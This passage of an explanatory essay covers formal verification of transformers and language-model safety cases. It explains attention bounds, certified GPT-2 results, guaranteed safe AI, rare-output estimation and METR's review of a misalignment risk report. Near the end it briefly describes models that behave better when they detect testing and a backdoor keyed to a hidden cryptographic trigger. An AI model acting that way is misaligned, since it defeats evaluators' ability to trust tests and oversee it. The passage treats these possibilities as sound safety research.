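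Verification becomes difficult far below that size. Language models are *transformers*, a type of network that can also classify images. On the 2026 competition's 200 queries about two such classifiers, α,β-CROWN had the best undisputed result, with 123 proofs (61.5 percent). An ordinary sample would have contained more easy queries, but according to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers also made the networks easier to verify by keeping them shallow and narrow, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and simplifying one of their operations. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about 1,700 times as many, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion.

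Parameter count is only part of the problem. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the competition's queries about VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which is more than the smallest GPT-2 has. Some of those queries let only a few pixels change, and the network has none of the operations that make transformers hard to bound.

### Why attention loosens the bounds

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. An *attention head* updates a token by mixing in information from the others. It computes a score *a*ⱼ for each token *j*, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function,

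*s*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / (exp(*a*₁) + exp(*a*₂) + …),

and outputs the weighted average of values computed from the tokens. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the operation as two matrix multiplications and a softmax. Each of these steps loosens the bounds.

In an ordinary layer, the verifier multiplies uncertain quantities by fixed weights, which a linear relaxation handles exactly. A score is a sum of products *qk* in which both factors depend on the input. If *q* and *k* each lie between −*r* and *r*, the tightest flat lower bounds on the product are

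*qk* ≥ *r*(*q* + *k*) − *r*²  and  *qk* ≥ −*r*(*q* + *k*) − *r*².

When *q* = *k* = 0, the bounds allow the product to be as low as −*r*², although its true value is 0. Doubling *r* quadruples this error. GPT-2 adds 64 such products for each attention score and divides the sum by 8, so the error in one score can reach 8*r*².

The softmax then magnifies the remaining imprecision. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, but the verifier can bound the difference between them only to within 3 either way. Under those bounds, the first token's weight could be anything from 5 to 95 percent. The head's output could then be almost any mixture of the two tokens' values, and the analysis of the next layer starts from that range.

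Bounding each weight separately also loses the fact that the weights add up to 100 percent. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens, whose weights lie between 50 and 70 percent, 30 and 50 percent, and 20 and 40 percent. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 50 percent. But the first token takes at least 50 percent and the third at least 20, which leaves at most 30 for the second, so the first token always leads by at least 20 points.

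Transformers also divide each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which depends on the input too. After this step, no number can exceed √(*d* − 1) in size, where *d* is how many numbers represent a token. For the smallest GPT-2 that limit is 27.7, and it holds for every possible text. A verifier can always use this limit when its own bounds are looser, but such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but gives no information about the query.

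Verifiers can remove some of the looseness. If each score's range is known, the head's output is highest or lowest when every score is at either the top or bottom of its range, because raising a score always pulls the output towards that token's value. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) aims to tighten the bounds by optimising the softmax exactly, but this does not help when the score ranges are already far too wide.

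### What current proofs about language models cover

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small changes to the embeddings could alter the token to which a GPT-2 attention head gives the most weight. The table shows the share of cases that each method certified as stable. The attack column is an upper limit on that share, because the attack changed the answer in all other cases.

| Model and layer | Perturbation size | Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Intervals | CROWN |
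|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

CROWN resolves 43.5 percent of cases, but almost none when the model has one more layer. The new method, which tracks the products in the scores and the sum of the weights, does much better. On the larger model, however, it takes about 45 minutes per input and still leaves half the cases undecided.

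The same paper also bounds GPT-2's final output. The predicted next token stayed ahead of the other 19 most likely candidates for 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the whole vocabulary for 20 of 50. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its error from samples and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, which was 2 for these results. A sample can miss the largest error, so a safety case should not list the results as proofs, even though the researchers found no counterexample in 450 tests. The perturbations are also so small, at most 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, that the original is the only real text in the region, and a single run of the model shows what it predicts there.

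Ladner and Althoff verify one layer at a time. Researchers who want to explain a language model often train a *replacement network*, which stands in for part of the model and has units that are easier to label. An auditor might refuse a request because the stand-in's active units are about pathogens. The verifier proves an upper limit on how far the stand-in can differ from the original within a region, and an attack gives a lower limit. On GPT-2, both limits rise in the later layers. The rising lower limit shows that the stand-ins get worse, which the upper limit alone could not show. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier's bounds in the training objective reduced the upper limit by about 90 percent.

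*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) brackets its results the same way and uses the gap between the limits to measure how loose the prover is. A weak attack also widens the gap, so the gap is a fair measure only when the attack is known to be strong.

Ladner and Althoff propose extending such results to a whole model by proving that every possible output of each block lies within the region already verified for the next block. The verified regions are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer. A longer proof may also fail because the property is false. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21 percent of their test cases.

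### When there is nothing to verify

Those changed predictions may not matter. If a synonym leads the model to continue with "large" instead of "big", the model has violated a robustness property but harmed nobody. The properties that do matter in a language model are that it should not deceive its users, sabotage its assigned work or help anyone build a weapon. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that formal verification scales badly and often cannot deal with semantic properties, which "typically do not have an analytical form".

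For ACAS Xu, the margin was a difference between scores. For large models, nobody has a formula that takes an answer and returns a number that is negative exactly when the answer would help an attacker. The input region is just as hard to define. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any sound method that only runs the model must, in the worst case, try every input. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that reads the weights can cover many inputs at once, but only if the set of inputs has a compact description, and the set of requests for help with a cyberattack has none.

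Loose bounds and missing definitions therefore call for different work:

| | The bound is too loose | No formal property exists |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "The next token stays the same throughout this region" | "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" |
| Result of running a verifier | "Unknown" | None, because there is no query |
| What could help | A tighter relaxation, a smaller region or a network that is easier to verify | A definition that people accept |
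| Effect of unlimited computing time | Settles the query | None |

An "unknown" verdict is evidence only about a property that someone has written down. No such written property exists for misuse, so a safety case that lists misuse as "unknown" alongside timeouts wrongly implies that a better verifier would settle it.

A developer can substitute a formal property. For example, a second network could score answers for harmfulness, and the verifier could try to prove that the score stays below a threshold. The value of the proof would depend on how accurate the scores are, because a harmful answer with a low score would not violate the property. Other properties, such as "the model never deletes a file outside this folder", are easy to state exactly. These usually do not require a proof about the language model, because an ordinary program can check each command before it runs, like the output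 check in the cruise-control example.

### Proofs built on an explanation

Where a property can be stated, understanding how the network works might shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this on transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest number in a list. In the main experiment, the list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, suggests that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight.

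The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Each proof gives a lower bound on accuracy. Typical results were:

| Strategy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | About 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers (262,144 cases) and assume the worst about the rest | About 98% |
| Replace the large tables in the second strategy with simpler descriptions | About 83% at best |
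| Simplify nearly everything | Less than 50% |

A proof that loses precision still supports a weaker statement, so none of these outcomes is "unknown". The paper found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so comparing the strategies also tests how faithful the explanation is.

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because of what the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. If each matrix is split into a part that the explanation covers and a remainder, multiplying out gives 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one remainder. The remainders look like noise, so most of their effects probably cancel, but a proof cannot rely on that. It has to either cover every entry, which makes it long, or add up the worst case for each term.

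This gets much worse with depth. Suppose each of 50 layers multiplies the output by an unexplained factor within 10 percent of 1. In the worst case, every factor is 1.1 and the output is 117 times too large. If the factors instead vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the typical error of the product is about 80 percent. Gross and colleagues identify such compounding, structureless errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs about larger models.

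Later work has improved the explanations more than it has increased the size of the models. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies small networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. Its proof takes 30 percent of the time needed to try every input and guarantees at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave only vacuous bounds, so attempting a proof exposed gaps that inspection had missed. The GPT-2 work described above covers a far larger model, but it certifies the behaviour of single heads and layers, not the model's performance on its task.

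### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that AI developers should aim for proofs anyway. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a powerful system should come with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model

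In the cruise-control argument from the section on unresolved regions, the world model is the physics of braking, the specification is the set of safe distances, and the verifier proves that the network always chooses an allowed acceleration. The case for extending this approach is that testing cannot cover rare situations, and that a sufficiently capable system might behave well only while people are testing it.

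Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to a symbolic model, not the physical world. Nobody can describe a human body, let alone a society, precisely enough to prove that an action will not harm it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include uncertainty and the guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm. This removes the need for an exact description, but somebody still has to show that the stated uncertainty is wide enough, and the proof does not cover any way of causing harm that the model leaves out.

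Another objection used to be that large formal proofs took teams of specialists years of work. That objection is much weaker now. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. AI systems have also solved open problems, where they had no human proof to translate.

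Making proofs easier to produce does not remove the other obstacles, however. Ladner and Althoff had AI tools formalise their paper's proofs in Lean, but this did not tighten their bounds on GPT-2, which are loose because of the relaxation. An AI prover can search for a better argument, but a short one may not exist if the network's good behaviour depends on millions of small effects that happen to cancel. The prover also needs a statement to prove. It could draft a definition of "does not help an attacker", but checking that the definition matches what people intend requires a judgement about the world.

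The programme is most convincing when it is applied to software that an AI system writes, rather than to the AI system itself. For example, an AI system could write the control software for a pump, together with a proof that the pressure never exceeds a limit. Engineers would check the limit and the physical model, and a small program would check the proof. Nobody would have to verify the language model that wrote the software, so an "unknown" verdict about its weights would not affect the argument. This approach does not cover a model that gives advice, negotiates or conducts research, because those outputs have no formal specification.

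### Estimates in place of proofs

If worst-case assumptions make a proof useless, a developer could drop them and ask for a reasonable estimate. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a general method of making such estimates, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It treats quantities as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise, then revises its estimate. Mathematicians already reason like this when they predict how often two primes differ by 2, though they cannot prove the prediction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good estimator should have but do not find one that has them all.

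The sum of 100 copies of the earlier two-input network shows why it is attractive to estimate the probability of failure instead. The sum's true maximum is 100, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 150. Suppose the inputs are random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a sum above 80 would be a failure. Each copy outputs 2/3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.236. If the copies are independent, the sum averages 66.7 with a standard deviation of 2.36, and a normal approximation gives a chance of about 8 in a billion that it exceeds 80. The property "the sum is at most 80" is false, because setting every input to 1 gives 100, but random inputs would almost never violate it.

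The exact probability is about 6 in 10 billion, so the estimate is more than ten times too high, which happens to be an error on the safe side. If all 100 copies received the same two inputs, the sum would exceed 80 whenever either input exceeded 0.8, which happens 36 percent of the time. An estimator that did not account for the shared inputs would still give 8 in a billion. Unlike a sound relaxation, which can only be too cautious, a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction by any amount.

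Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested practical methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Given a precise distribution of input texts, each method had to estimate how often the model would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. The true probabilities were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000, and the researchers measured them with more than four billion samples. The methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually never see the token. They compared two approaches:

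- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples mostly from those, and corrects for having done so.
- *Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the token.

Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But like an attack, importance sampling can miss the relevant inputs, and it then underestimates the probability. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic code computed from the input equals one particular 256-bit value. No search will find such an input, and no known method could prove that none exists. A heuristic estimator could treat the 256 bits as coin flips and put the probability at 1 in 2²⁵⁶. That estimate would be good for ordinary users but worthless against somebody who knows an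 input that produces that value.

A heuristic estimate could support a claim about a share of operating time, as the sampling limit in the earlier fragment does, but without a stated confidence. The developer would have to show that the method had been accurate on similar networks where the answer is known. The method also needs a distribution of inputs and a formal property, such as "outputs this token". "Helps an attacker" is not a formal property, so heuristic estimation can replace some "unknown" verdicts, but not where the property still lacks a formal definition.

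### Inconclusive evidence about frontier models

Developers of the most capable models therefore build their safety cases mainly from tests, expert judgement and monitoring. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why the methods of aviation and nuclear engineering do not carry over directly to AI. Engineers design an aircraft component to a specification, but developers discover what a language model can do after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against either, so a developer argues that the model is no worse than an existing system, which may itself never have been certified.

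Barrett and colleagues examine an *inability* argument, which claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Other safety cases argue that safeguards would stop a dangerous model, or that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities. The evidence for inability is mostly a list of tasks the model failed. The model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools, so the value of this evidence, like that of a failed attack, depends on how often the tests reveal an ability that exists.

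Barrett and colleagues quantify such doubts with a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. They use language models instead of experts, which makes the procedure easy to repeat and its reasoning open to inspection. The estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may share blind spots, much as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a faulty library. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters.

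In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one such outside review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

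METR's two conclusions are compatible, just as an unresolved query can be probably safe and still unproved. Its doubt about its own methods is like the doubt left by an attack whose success rate nobody has measured. Its reliance on limited capabilities is like accepting an unresolved region because a violation there could do little harm. This justification weakens as models become more capable, even if the evidence about alignment stays the same.

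Testing for misalignment differs from verification in other ways. An "unknown" verdict concerns an exact statement and often comes with a proved bound on how bad a violation could be, and more computation may resolve it with a proof. More testing for misalignment might find a clear case, but no number of good results would prove its absence. The estimates of proof and attack rates also relied on queries that a stronger tool had settled, and no such tool exists for misalignment. Researchers can train models to misbehave in known ways and count how many an audit catches, much as SoundnessBench tests verifiers with planted counterexamples, but misbehaviour that arises by itself may look different.

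A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than in use. A verifier avoids this problem because it computes bounds from the weights, not from the network's behaviour in a trial. Its results hold as long as the weights stay the same. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications rely on models that another company can update without notice, so even a valid proof may describe a model that is no longer running.
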